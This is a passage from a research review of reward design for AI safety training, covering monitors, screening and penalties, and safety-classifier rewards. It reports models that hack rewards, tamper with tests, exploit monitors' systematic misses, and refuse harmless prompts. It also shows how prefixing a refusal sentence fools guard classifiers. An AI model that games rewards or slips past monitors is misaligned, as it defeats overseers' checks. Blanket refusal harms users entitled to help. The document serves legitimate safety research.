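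| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the real monitors, because they missed more hacks than simulated monitors of similar accuracy would have. As a result, hacking yielded slightly more reward than honest work under the judge, and much more under the probe, before the policy had learned to exploit either. But this can't be the whole explanation, because hacking also yielded more reward under the 70% simulated monitor, which still did at least as well as the real ones.

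The pattern of the errors probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of hacks. If it misses them at random, every kind of hack averages 0.8 points, and the policy gains nothing by switching from one kind to another. If it always misses the same 10%, those hacks earn the full 3.5 points each time, more than any other behaviour except a correct solution, which is harder to produce. Training makes them more common, so the monitor's miss rate rises even though the monitor hasn't changed. A test set collected before training can't show this, because it contains too few of the responses the policy will later favour.

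Screening is more vulnerable to missed hacks than a penalty is, even when the monitor's errors are random. A penalty keeps flagged hacks in the update, where they lower the average reward for hacking. Screening removes them, so the only hacks left are the ones the monitor missed, each with its full 3.5 points. A missed hack has a positive advantage whenever the mean reward of the passing responses is below 3.5. A better monitor misses fewer hacks but doesn't reverse the direction of the update. If hacks become so common that the monitor drops most of each group, the few it misses can make up most of the remaining responses.

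A second judge may not help much, because different judges can make the same errors. In three runs with the Qwen3 judge, its accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three judges not used in those runs became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same responses. More capable judges were more reliable when the team trained models against them. GLM 5.1 had scored about the same as Qwen3 235B before training, but models trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

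Hacking also fell when honest attempts earned reward more often. Without any monitor, every run hacked on the standard problems, of which the original model solved about 20%. On an easier set, of which it solved 49%, only 60% of runs hacked.

Wong and colleagues then combined these changes in the other two environments, using easier problems, more sensitive thresholds, and either a more capable judge or, for probes, screening instead of penalties. In medical chat, this cut the model's rate of agreeing with wrong suggestions by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In biography writing, the improved judge cut invented detail by 86.2 points. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points, and a penalty would have worked slightly better than screening. The probe had detected 68% of hacks in tests but only about 30% of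 those that emerged during training.

### From reward hacking to unsafe answers

The derivation applies to any filter, so screening out unsafe answers does not directly discourage them either. The damage from an unsafe answer that the filter misses depends on the reward model. The hacks in these experiments earned high rewards by design. A reward model that scores only helpfulness might rate a missed unsafe answer just as highly, but one that also penalises harm could score it below the average passing response, and the update would then make it less likely.

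Models can also find an acceptable response more easily on harmful prompts. Qwen3-4B had to solve a difficult programming problem to earn full reward without hacking, whereas almost any chat model can write a refusal that passes the filter. However, the hacks emerged during training, while a model may give unsafe answers to some prompts from the first step, in which case screening would immediately shrink the groups for those prompts. The experiments also used only one small model with reasoning turned off, and a larger model might find a monitor's errors sooner.

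Dropping bad examples seems to work better before reinforcement learning starts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for an arithmetic game. In about 1.2% of them, o4-mini cheated by tampering with the tests or the problem. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in more than 96% of its final test answers. When the team removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any method they tried. Penalties during reinforcement learning brought cheating below 20% and preserved the model's ability to solve problems honestly.

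A model never learns to imitate an example that was removed from its fine-tuning data. During reinforcement learning, the policy already produces the behaviour, so dropping the flagged cases leaves that tendency in place. Khalifa and colleagues had exact labels for every example, which a safety team would not have. But a team has to check a fine-tuning set only once, so it can review the examples more slowly and carefully than it could review every response during training.

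## Using safety and refusal classifiers as the reward

Screening leaves blocked drafts out of the update. Training can instead keep those drafts and give them a low reward when a classifier flags them. The policy-gradient formula needs no correction because the scored text is exactly what the policy wrote. What the model learns then depends on how the reward incorporates the classifier's output and on the classifier's mistakes.

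### Pushing blocked responses down

In the three-response example, if the code scores the unsafe answer U at 0 instead of the 0.6 it received for the filter's refusal, the mean reward falls from 0.51 to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.21.

| Raw response | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Expected push on logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U, unsafe answer | 0.5 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.105 |
| N, model's own refusal | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.39 | +0.078 |
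| H, safe partial answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.09 | +0.027 |

The push on U was +0.045 when it received the same reward as the refusal, and 0 under screening. Now training directly lowers U's probability and raises the probability of both safe responses.

U, the unsafe answer, loses probability if it scores below 0.42, the mean reward of the other two responses. But H, a mediocre safe answer, also loses probability unless U scores below 0.18, because a milder penalty on U leaves the overall mean above H's reward of 0.3. A penalty just large enough to discourage an unsafe answer can therefore also discourage a mediocre safe one.

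With a KL weight of 0.1, penalizing the unsafe answer (U) reduces how often the optimal policy writes it to about 0.6%, from 70% when U earned the same reward as a refusal. The policy writes the refusal (N) 92.5% of the time and the partial answer (H) only 6.9%, because the reward model in the example scores a refusal twice as high as a partial answer.

### Why a safety score alone favours refusing everything

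If the reward is just the safety classifier's output, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, N and H get the same reward. Training with a perfect classifier would therefore not favor either.

Real classifiers sometimes flag safe answers on sensitive subjects, but they hardly ever flag refusals such as "I can't help with that". If the classifier wrongly flags a safe answer one time in ten, that answer gets an average reward of 0.9 and a refusal gets 1, so the policy with the highest reward always refuses. A KL penalty would limit refusals to about 64% of responses at a weight of 0.1, but they would reach 99% at a weight of 0.02.

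Refusing is also easier to learn, because the same refusal works for every prompt, while a useful safe answer has to be different each time. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, give this as a reason to expect blanket refusals, which they saw in their own early runs. When they trained a small reasoning model only on harmful prompts, with a reward for safety, the reward quickly levelled off, the responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless and ambiguous requests as well.

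A reward model trained on human comparisons can have the same fault. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI training run in which the model refused every harmless prompt in the test set and got a "perfect" safety score. The comparison data for harmless prompts contained too few low-ranked refusals, so the reward model did not learn to penalize refusing them.

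### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a direct comparison between a safety-only reward and one that also counts helpfulness and refusals. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, and used the 4B version of its guard model as the classifier. The guard-only reward was:

r = 1 if the guard labels both the reasoning and the answer "safe", and 0 otherwise

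The "controversial" label counted as not safe. The hybrid reward added h, a helpfulness score from a separate reward model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

- r = min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- r = min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal
- r = h otherwise

The minimum caps the reward at −10 for an unsafe response, however helpful it is, and at −5 for a refusal. A refusal therefore earns more than an unsafe answer in most cases, but less than any safe answer with a helpfulness score above −5. The caps also hide differences in severity, because all unsafe responses with h above −10 earn exactly −10.

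All the training prompts were harmful. They were the prompts with mixed outcomes described earlier, taken from WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes plain harmful requests and requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Training used Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a relative of GRPO.

The team tested the policy on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's evaluation set. A much larger Qwen model and WildGuard, an open safety classifier from another group, each judged the safety of the responses, and WildGuard also identified refusals. The team did not use Qwen3Guard to measure safety because the policy might have learned to exploit that model's errors.

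| Mode and reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refused | Arena-Hard v2 win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning, before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| No reasoning, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| No reasoning, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning, before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
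| Reasoning, hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The guard-only model reached almost perfect safety by refusing nearly everything. In the mode without reasoning, it refused 96.6% of the 2,210 prompts, harmful and harmless combined, or about 2,135. Only 2,000 of the prompts were harmful, so it must have refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless ones.

The hybrid model's 5.3% refusal rate is harder to interpret. It amounts to about 117 refusals, which could have been mostly responses to harmless prompts or mostly responses to harmful ones. The figure does show that the model rarely refused harmful requests outright. It usually wrote something else that the judges accepted as safe, such as general information or a redirection.

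The measured safety of those replies depends on the judge. Without reasoning, the larger Qwen model labelled 13.5% of the hybrid model's responses unsafe, seven times as many as WildGuard did. The hybrid reward's looser cutoff may also explain part of the safety gap between the two rewards, because the hybrid formula penalised only text labelled unsafe, while the guard-only formula also withheld reward from controversial text.

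Scores on Arena-Hard v2, a test of general helpfulness, rose slightly under the hybrid reward and fell slightly under the guard-only reward. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy with reasoning fell from 55.9% to 51.2% under the hybrid reward and to 53.1% under the guard-only reward. Most changes in mathematics and coding scores were within about two points.

### Adding a safety score to the reward

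Caps are one way to combine the signals. An older method adds them. Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's written policy into simple yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model estimated the probability φᵢ that each statement was true of a response, and the total reward was:

R_total(x, y) = R(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

R is a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To choose the weights wᵢ, the team generated responses of known quality for each prompt, including an ideal one, some flawed ones and one with forbidden content. It then fitted the weights so that better responses outscored worse ones by at least 1. The rules depended on the type of prompt, so a refusal gained reward when the policy required it and lost reward when the model should have answered.

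In human evaluations, the model trained with these rules avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and avoided over-refusal 97.0% of the time. A model trained on human safety comparisons scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. The rules required only 518 hand-labelled responses, but also a policy detailed enough to specify the right kind of reply to each request.

A fixed weight on safety can become too large or too small as the model changes. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, made the weight adjustable. They trained one model to score helpfulness, R, and another to score harm, C, with positive costs for unsafe responses and negative costs for safe ones. The aim was to maximise the average R while keeping the average C below a limit. In practice, the policy trains on

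R(x, y) − λC(x, y)

where the multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Since λ stays constant within each policy update, the score-function estimator works as usual.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones did worse than the multiplier. Harmful responses to the team's evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training. Each round used new human labels, and the second and third included deliberate attacks on the model. Harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost than when they used their own cost model.

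### When safe prompts pay for unsafe ones

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, which lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In the paper's example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

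Their method, RePO, counts only the positive part of the cost:

R(x, y) − λ max(C(x, y), 0)

The average penalty in the example is now 2.5, and it can fall to zero only if the second response becomes safe. The multiplier now grows in proportion to the remaining violations, up to a cap, and never falls.

Treating negative costs as zero, as RePO does, should also reduce over-refusal, although Peng and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to improve safety. For example, suppose two responses to the same prompt are both safe: a refusal with R = 0 and C = −10, and a useful answer with R = 3 and C = −2. With λ = 1, the Safe RLHF formula gives the refusal 10 and the useful answer 5, so training favours refusing. RePO gives them 0 and 3, so training favours the useful answer.

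In a test of the compensation problem, the model's average cost was already below the limit before training, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make it safer, while training with the rectified cost steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses.

Alpaca-7B gave safe responses 96.1% of the time after training with RePO and 90.6% after training with Safe RLHF. Its average helpfulness score rose by 1.01 with RePO and fell by 0.71 with Safe RLHF. For Llama 3.2-3B, the safety rates were 91.5% and 76.7%. These safety rates come from the same cost model that supplied the training penalty, so they may overstate safety for both methods. GPT-4, judging a largely different set of prompts, also rated RePO's Alpaca responses safe more often than Safe RLHF's, but the rates were only 72.0% and 51.2%, so the absolute level of safety is much less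 certain than the ranking.

### Rewarding help within the rules

A multiplied reward makes safety a condition for earning anything from helpfulness. OpenAI used this approach in GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. For each response to a safety-related prompt, one reward model gives a helpfulness score h and another a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is:

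r = h × s

A response that follows the policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and minor violations fall in between. A response can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. A severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little reward because its h is low, so the model can increase its reward by adding something useful.

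The sliding safety score also separates minor violations from severe ones, which a yes-or-no filter does not. But an answer with a minor violation can then receive a higher reward than a fully compliant one. For example, a detailed answer that breaks the policy slightly and scores h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 receives a reward of 0.63, more than a fully compliant answer with h = 0.6.

Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational details, and a refusal that redirects the user. Older training had taught models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show how brittle that approach was by comparing two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The older model o3 answered the technically worded request in full and refused the blunter one.

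Yuan and colleagues built two models that differed only in their safety training and tested both on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each. The model trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and on malicious prompts its safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers judged the extra failures likely to be less serious.

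Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts, mainly about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and the safe-completion model gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. Reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

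The difference between OpenAI's released models was larger. A grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But these models also differed in architecture, training data and general ability. On the same prompts, the two matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

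### A different reward for each kind of prompt

Kim and colleagues avoided combining safety and helpfulness in a single score. Their method, TARS, uses one reward for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. On a harmful prompt, OpenAI's Moderation API scores the final answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and harassment. Let m be the highest of these scores and g the output of a general reward model. The rewards are:

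- harmful prompt: r = 1 if m < 0.1, and r = 1 − m otherwise
- harmless prompt: r = σ(g), where σ is the logistic function

Either reward is zero if the response does not put its reasoning between the required markers. Once a response scores below the 0.1 cutoff, making it safer does not increase the reward, which leaves the model some freedom to try different safe answers.

On harmful prompts, this reward favours refusal, as any safety-only score does. Harmless prompts counteract that bias because refusing them earns little. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 2,000 prompts at a time and varied the proportion of harmful ones from 10% to 90%. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and half came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. Training on more harmful prompts produced a safer model that refused more and reasoned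 less. Adding the OR-Bench prompts reduced refusals at a similar level of safety.

Training with the reward also worked better than imitating examples. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the TARS model resisted 94.5% of attacks by PAIR, a method in which another language model keeps rewording a harmful request. A model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a larger model resisted 73.0%. (Both figures leave out the few responses with broken formatting.)

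The split depends on the prompts being labeled correctly. If a harmful request gets into the harmless set, TARS applies no safety score to the answer, so a detailed unsafe response can earn a high reward. OpenAI's method doesn't have this weakness because it scores both safety and helpfulness on every safety-related prompt. Kim and colleagues tried using their general reward model on harmful prompts as well, and it gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusal, but over a narrower range.

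### Opposite rewards for reasoning and answer

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) split the reward between the model's reasoning and its answer. They had found that open reasoning models seldom considered a harmful reading of a request in any detail, and that when the reasoning did become harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. Their method, SEAR, rewards the model for exploring the harmful reading and then giving a safe answer. Thinking a request through is meant to help the model distinguish dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

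On harmful prompts, with m again the highest Moderation API score, the two rewards are:

- reasoning: min(m(reasoning), 0.3)
- answer: 1 − m(answer)

The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to make the reasoning more harmful than that. Harmless prompts have a single reward for helpfulness.

Adding the two rewards and applying the total to every token did not work. Answers became safe early in training, and the reasoning reward then dominated. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then left out responses whose answers had already reached the maximum safety score, but this made the reasoning less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. They succeeded by giving the reasoning tokens only the reasoning reward and the answer tokens only the answer reward, with separate GRPO averages and standard deviations for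 each.

The researchers combined resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts into one score from 0 to 1. All three versions in the table started from the same 1.5B model, and each result comes from averaging the weights of four training runs. The last column shows how safe the model's answers to a set of requests called ClearHarm were after the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text.

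| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined score | Answer safety after harmful reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 0.892 | 0.869 |
| Reasoning and answer added together | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Separate rewards (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 |

SEAR also scored higher than a 7B model trained with TARS, at 0.909. However, averaging the weights left one final model for each method, so the results don't show how much the scores vary between runs. The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so uneven rates score higher than even ones with the same average. A model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would score 0.71, slightly more than one that scored 0.7 on both measures.

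Unlike SEAR, the Qwen Team's hybrid reward penalizes unsafe reasoning, giving a response that contains it at most −10. SEAR's approach is suitable only where users can't read the reasoning, because harmful details in the reasoning could be as useful to them as harmful details in the answer.

### What classifier errors do to the reward

All of these rewards contain the errors of the models that compute them. Mu and colleagues found that using smaller models to check responses against their rules increased over-refusal but left safety about the same. On hand-labelled examples, the largest model was right 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

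Wong and colleagues' work on reward hacking suggests that systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) identified one such error in guard models, which often treat the wording of a refusal as evidence of safety even when harmful content follows it.

The cause is probably the training data. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half of them are refusals, and none of those refusals are labeled harmful. A classifier can therefore do well on this data by learning that "I cannot" means safe.

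Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the beginning of 282 harmful responses without changing the rest. They tried three such sentences on nine guard models. At least one of the three changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the responses, while at least one of three unrelated sentences did so on 0.7%. The rate for the refusal sentences was 8.9% with the smallest Qwen3Guard model and 6.0% with the largest. It was about 5% with two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data, which includes more varied examples of safe responses, and this was close to their rates for unrelated sentences.

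WildGuard missed 32.6% of the harmful responses. Adding "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to them raised that share to about 70%. If a team gave a reward of 1 whenever WildGuard classified a response as safe, adding this sentence would raise the average reward for a harmful response from about 0.33 to about 0.70.

If the reward includes both safety and helpfulness, a response that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful details could earn credit for both, which is more than a real refusal would get. With a safety-only reward, the policy would have little reason to use this trick, because a real refusal already earns almost 1.

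A separate refusal classifier doesn't reliably catch this error, even though the hybrid reward caps anything it labels a refusal at −5, because one error often occurs without the other. When a refusal sentence made the largest Qwen3Guard model change its verdict to harmless, the model also changed its refusal label only 18.6% of the time. In most of the other cases, the hybrid formula would give a harmful answer the full helpfulness score. These cases made up only about 2.5% of the trials, but training could make them more common. Feng and colleagues didn't test the 4B guard that the Qwen Team used as a reward or train a policy against any guard, so it is unknown whether a model would learn to exploit this error.

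The same weakness makes WildGuard's scores for the hybrid model doubtful, because that model's replies may often decline one part of a request and answer another. The weakness doesn't fully explain WildGuard's higher safety scores, since WildGuard also gave higher scores before training.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the guards by finding the attention heads and neurons that produced the error and switching them off. They switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the heads and neurons, depending on the guard. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and accuracy on unaltered responses hardly changed. In the largest Qwen3Guard model, the rate fell from 6.0% to zero for sentences at the beginning of a response, but 0.7% of verdicts still changed when the sentence came at the end.

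## Training a model away from the filter's threshold

A safety classifier is usually least reliable on responses that score close to its threshold. Ball and Haupt argue that ordinary safety training makes this worse, because a model trained only to get past a filter writes some responses that score just below the threshold. They think developers should optimise the model and the filter as one system. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for responses that the filter can classify with confidence.

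### Why responses gather near the threshold

Suppose the filter blocks any response that scores 0.5 or more, and training subtracts a fixed penalty for each block. Responses that score 0.05 and 0.49 both avoid the penalty. If extra detail makes an answer more helpful but also raises its score, the reward keeps rising until the score is just below 0.5. If the classifier is calibrated, so that its scores match the true frequency of unsafe responses, then 49% of the responses that score 0.49 are unsafe, and the filter lets all of them through.

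Training could penalise the score t directly, with a reward of −t, so that a lower score always gets a higher reward. But this also rewards the model for turning a draft that scores 0.95 into one that scores 0.55. The filter blocks both, and the chance that it has blocked a safe response rises from 5% to 45%.

### The theorem

Ball and Haupt put a value on each outcome. A delivered response is worth u to the user and costs society 1 if it is unsafe. A blocked response costs the user λ if it was safe, and nothing if it was unsafe. Since t is the probability that the response is unsafe, the expected value is

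- u − t if the filter delivers the response
- −λ(1 − t) if the filter blocks it

If u is the same for every response, delivering gets worse as t rises and blocking gets better. The best threshold is the score at which the two are equal:

τ = (u + λ) / (1 + λ)

The value falls as t approaches this threshold from below and rises again above it, so it is lowest at the threshold itself. With u = 0.25 and λ = 0.5, the best threshold is 0.5:

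| Score t | Filter's action | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Delivers | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | Delivers | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | Blocks | −0.25 |
| 0.55 | Blocks | −0.225 |
| 0.95 | Blocks | −0.025 |

A clearly unsafe response that the filter blocks is therefore better for the system than a borderline one that it delivers.

The proof depends on a calibrated classifier, a fixed policy and a constant u. The constant u is the least realistic of these assumptions. On dual-use questions, for example, a more detailed answer is often both more useful and riskier. If the borderline response, which scores 0.45, were worth 0.85 to the user instead of 0.25, its expected value would be 0.40, the highest in the table and twice that of the response that scores 0.05.

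The theorem is also limited because it assumes a fixed policy. It compares responses under a given filter, but doesn't show that training a model with a reward for avoiding the boundary produces a better system, or that the classifier stays calibrated after the model's writing changes.

### The reward

Boundary Guidance adds the distance from 0.5 to a reward model's score for helpfulness:

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

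If three responses are equally helpful, those that score 0.05 and 0.95 each get a bonus of 0.45, and the one that scores 0.45 gets a bonus of 0.05. (An earlier version of the paper printed the reward as u + t above 0.5 and u − t below it, which would give the response at 0.95 a full point more than the one at 0.05. Both versions report the same main results, so this was probably a misprint.)

Below 0.5, Boundary Guidance's reward and a simple penalty of −t push the score down at the same rate. They differ only on drafts that the filter blocks, where the penalty still pushes the score down but Boundary Guidance pushes it up.

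The reward also departs from the theory by giving a blocked response u for its raw text, whereas in the value model a blocked response gives the user nothing. A detailed harmful draft can therefore receive a higher reward than a refusal if the reward model scores it as more helpful.

Even with equal helpfulness scores, the reward can favour unsafe text. Suppose that in the earlier three-response example, the unsafe answer U scores 0.95, the model's own refusal N scores 0.05 and the safe partial answer H scores 0.45. With starting probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, the expected pushes on the logits are +0.06 for U, +0.024 for N and −0.084 for H. U gains the most because the policy samples it most often. H loses because its score is close to the filter's threshold, even though OpenAI's safe-completion training is meant to encourage answers like it.

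### The experiment

Ball and Haupt used GRPO to train Gemma-2-9B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters). The value of t came from Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier from Meta. The 7,880 training prompts consisted of 4,000 jailbreaks, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. Each model wrote eight responses of at most 96 tokens to each prompt, so training covered only the first few sentences of a long answer.

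The evaluation ran each model behind the filter on 1,000 new prompts. GPT-4.1 rated the results from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. Other models were trained on each part of the reward alone. The guard-only reward was −t below 0.5 and −(1 − t) above it, which equals |t − 0.5| − 0.5. Each table cell gives helpfulness, then harmfulness.

| Model | Before training | Reward model only | Guard only | Boundary Guidance |
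| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.26 / 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.66 / 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harmfulness in all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly in the smallest Qwen model and in Gemma, and the small drop in the 14B model was not significant.

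With the guard-only reward, the smallest model refused almost everything, which explains its helpfulness score of 1.40. Ball and Haupt suggest that it was too small to optimise this reward properly. The three larger models did about as well without the reward model as with it.

It is much less clear that avoiding the threshold caused the improvement. Training on the reward model alone made the smallest model more helpful and less harmful than Boundary Guidance did. It also produced a more helpful 14B model with similar harmfulness, and the two methods gave practically the same results for the 7B model. Adding the guard's score to the reward model clearly helped only Gemma, cutting its harmfulness from 0.11 to 0.04.

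The scale of the two terms may explain this. Ball and Haupt used the reward model's scores without rescaling them, while the distance term cannot exceed 0.5. If helpfulness scores in a group differ by several points, the distance term will rarely change which response wins. Doubling the distance term's weight for the 7B model made almost no difference.

The study also has no run that trained a model only to get past the filter, which would be the most direct test of its main claim. A reward of −t would do this, but it would differ from the guard-only reward only on blocked drafts. Before training, the filter blocked between 33 and 178 of each model's 1,000 test responses, so the two rewards might have given similar results.

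The results differed by type of prompt, which the averages don't show. On direct harmful questions, harmfulness fell in every model, including from 0.42 to 0.09 in the 7B model, but the three larger models also became less helpful, by 0.18 to 0.33 points. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this tradeoff. The ratings alone don't show whether the models refused more or the filter blocked more, because either would lower both scores.

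Two further checks weaken the guard-only results. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7B model with PPO instead of GRPO, neither harmfulness nor helpfulness changed significantly. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, harmfulness still fell in all four models, but helpfulness rose only in the 14B model. Helpfulness in the 7B model fell by 0.24 points, compared with a gain of 0.03 under GPT-4.1. Ball and Haupt ran each setting only once, so their significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

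### Rewarding text that is easy to block

Ball and Haupt defend rewarding clearly unsafe text by arguing that the filter will catch it. Their value model assigns no penalty to blocking an unsafe response. This makes safety depend on the filter, as in the earlier cases where a filter replaced the model's drafts. But Boundary Guidance can also reward a draft for being more flagrantly unsafe. Ball and Haupt tested the models only with the filter on.

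Another experiment shows that the filter doesn't catch enough even when it stays on. In a prompt-aware variant, Llama Guard 2 first classified the prompt. If it judged the prompt safe, the reward was −t as usual. If it judged the prompt unsafe, the reward was −(1 − t), so a refusal with t = 0.02 received −0.98 and a flagrantly harmful answer with t = 0.95 received −0.05. This was meant to make harmful answers easier to block.

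| Model | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmfulness | Responses blocked, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.25 | 0.00 | 178 → 417 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.24 | +0.10 | 88 → 360 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.22 | +0.09 | 55 → 289 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.25 | +0.13 | 33 → 305 |

The filter blocked many more responses, which lowered helpfulness, but enough harmful ones got through to raise harmfulness in three of the four models. Ball and Haupt conclude that the reward had trained the models out of refusing. One harmful response that passed the filter opened with an apology for having to provide the information. The apology may have misled the classifier in the way Feng and colleagues found with other guard models.

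Boundary Guidance did not have this effect, probably because the models started out fairly safe. Most of their drafts scored below 0.5, where the reward pushes towards safer text. A model that began with many flagrantly harmful drafts could move towards more harmful text.

### When the classifier is confident and wrong

Moving responses away from the threshold helps only if the classifier is more accurate farther from it. Ball and Haupt list this as a limitation and warn that current classifiers may not be accurate enough for very high-stakes uses, even far from the threshold.

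Llama Guard 2 is a poorly calibrated safety classifier. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 23.2 percentage points on four sets of responses. In another test, the gap ranged from 6 to 39 points, depending on which of ten models had written the responses. Training a model could change the gap in a similar way by changing how the model writes.

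Suppose the filter always scores one kind of answer 0.05, but those answers are unsafe 60% of the time. Boundary Guidance gives them the same 0.45 bonus as a safe answer. If the reward model also scores them highly, training makes them more common, as happened with the monitors' systematic errors in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

The prompt can also cause a guard model to misclassify a response. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of responses classified as unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. With a guard like these, a safe answer to a harmful request could start with a score above 0.5, and Boundary Guidance would then reward the model for making the answer look more dangerous.

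Boundary Guidance gave worse results when Ball and Haupt used weaker classifiers, including ShieldGemma 2B. The fixed cutoff of 0.5 may be part of the reason. Lek and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 2B ranks responses well, scoring 91 and 87 out of 100 on two test sets by a measure that covers all thresholds. But its F1 scores at a threshold of 0.5 were only 26 and 25. If every response it flagged was unsafe, it caught only about 15% of the unsafe ones. Most unsafe responses scored below 0.5, where the reward rises as the score falls, whether or not the text becomes safer. A threshold fitted to ShieldGemma's own scores might work better, and the theorem assumes a well-chosen threshold.

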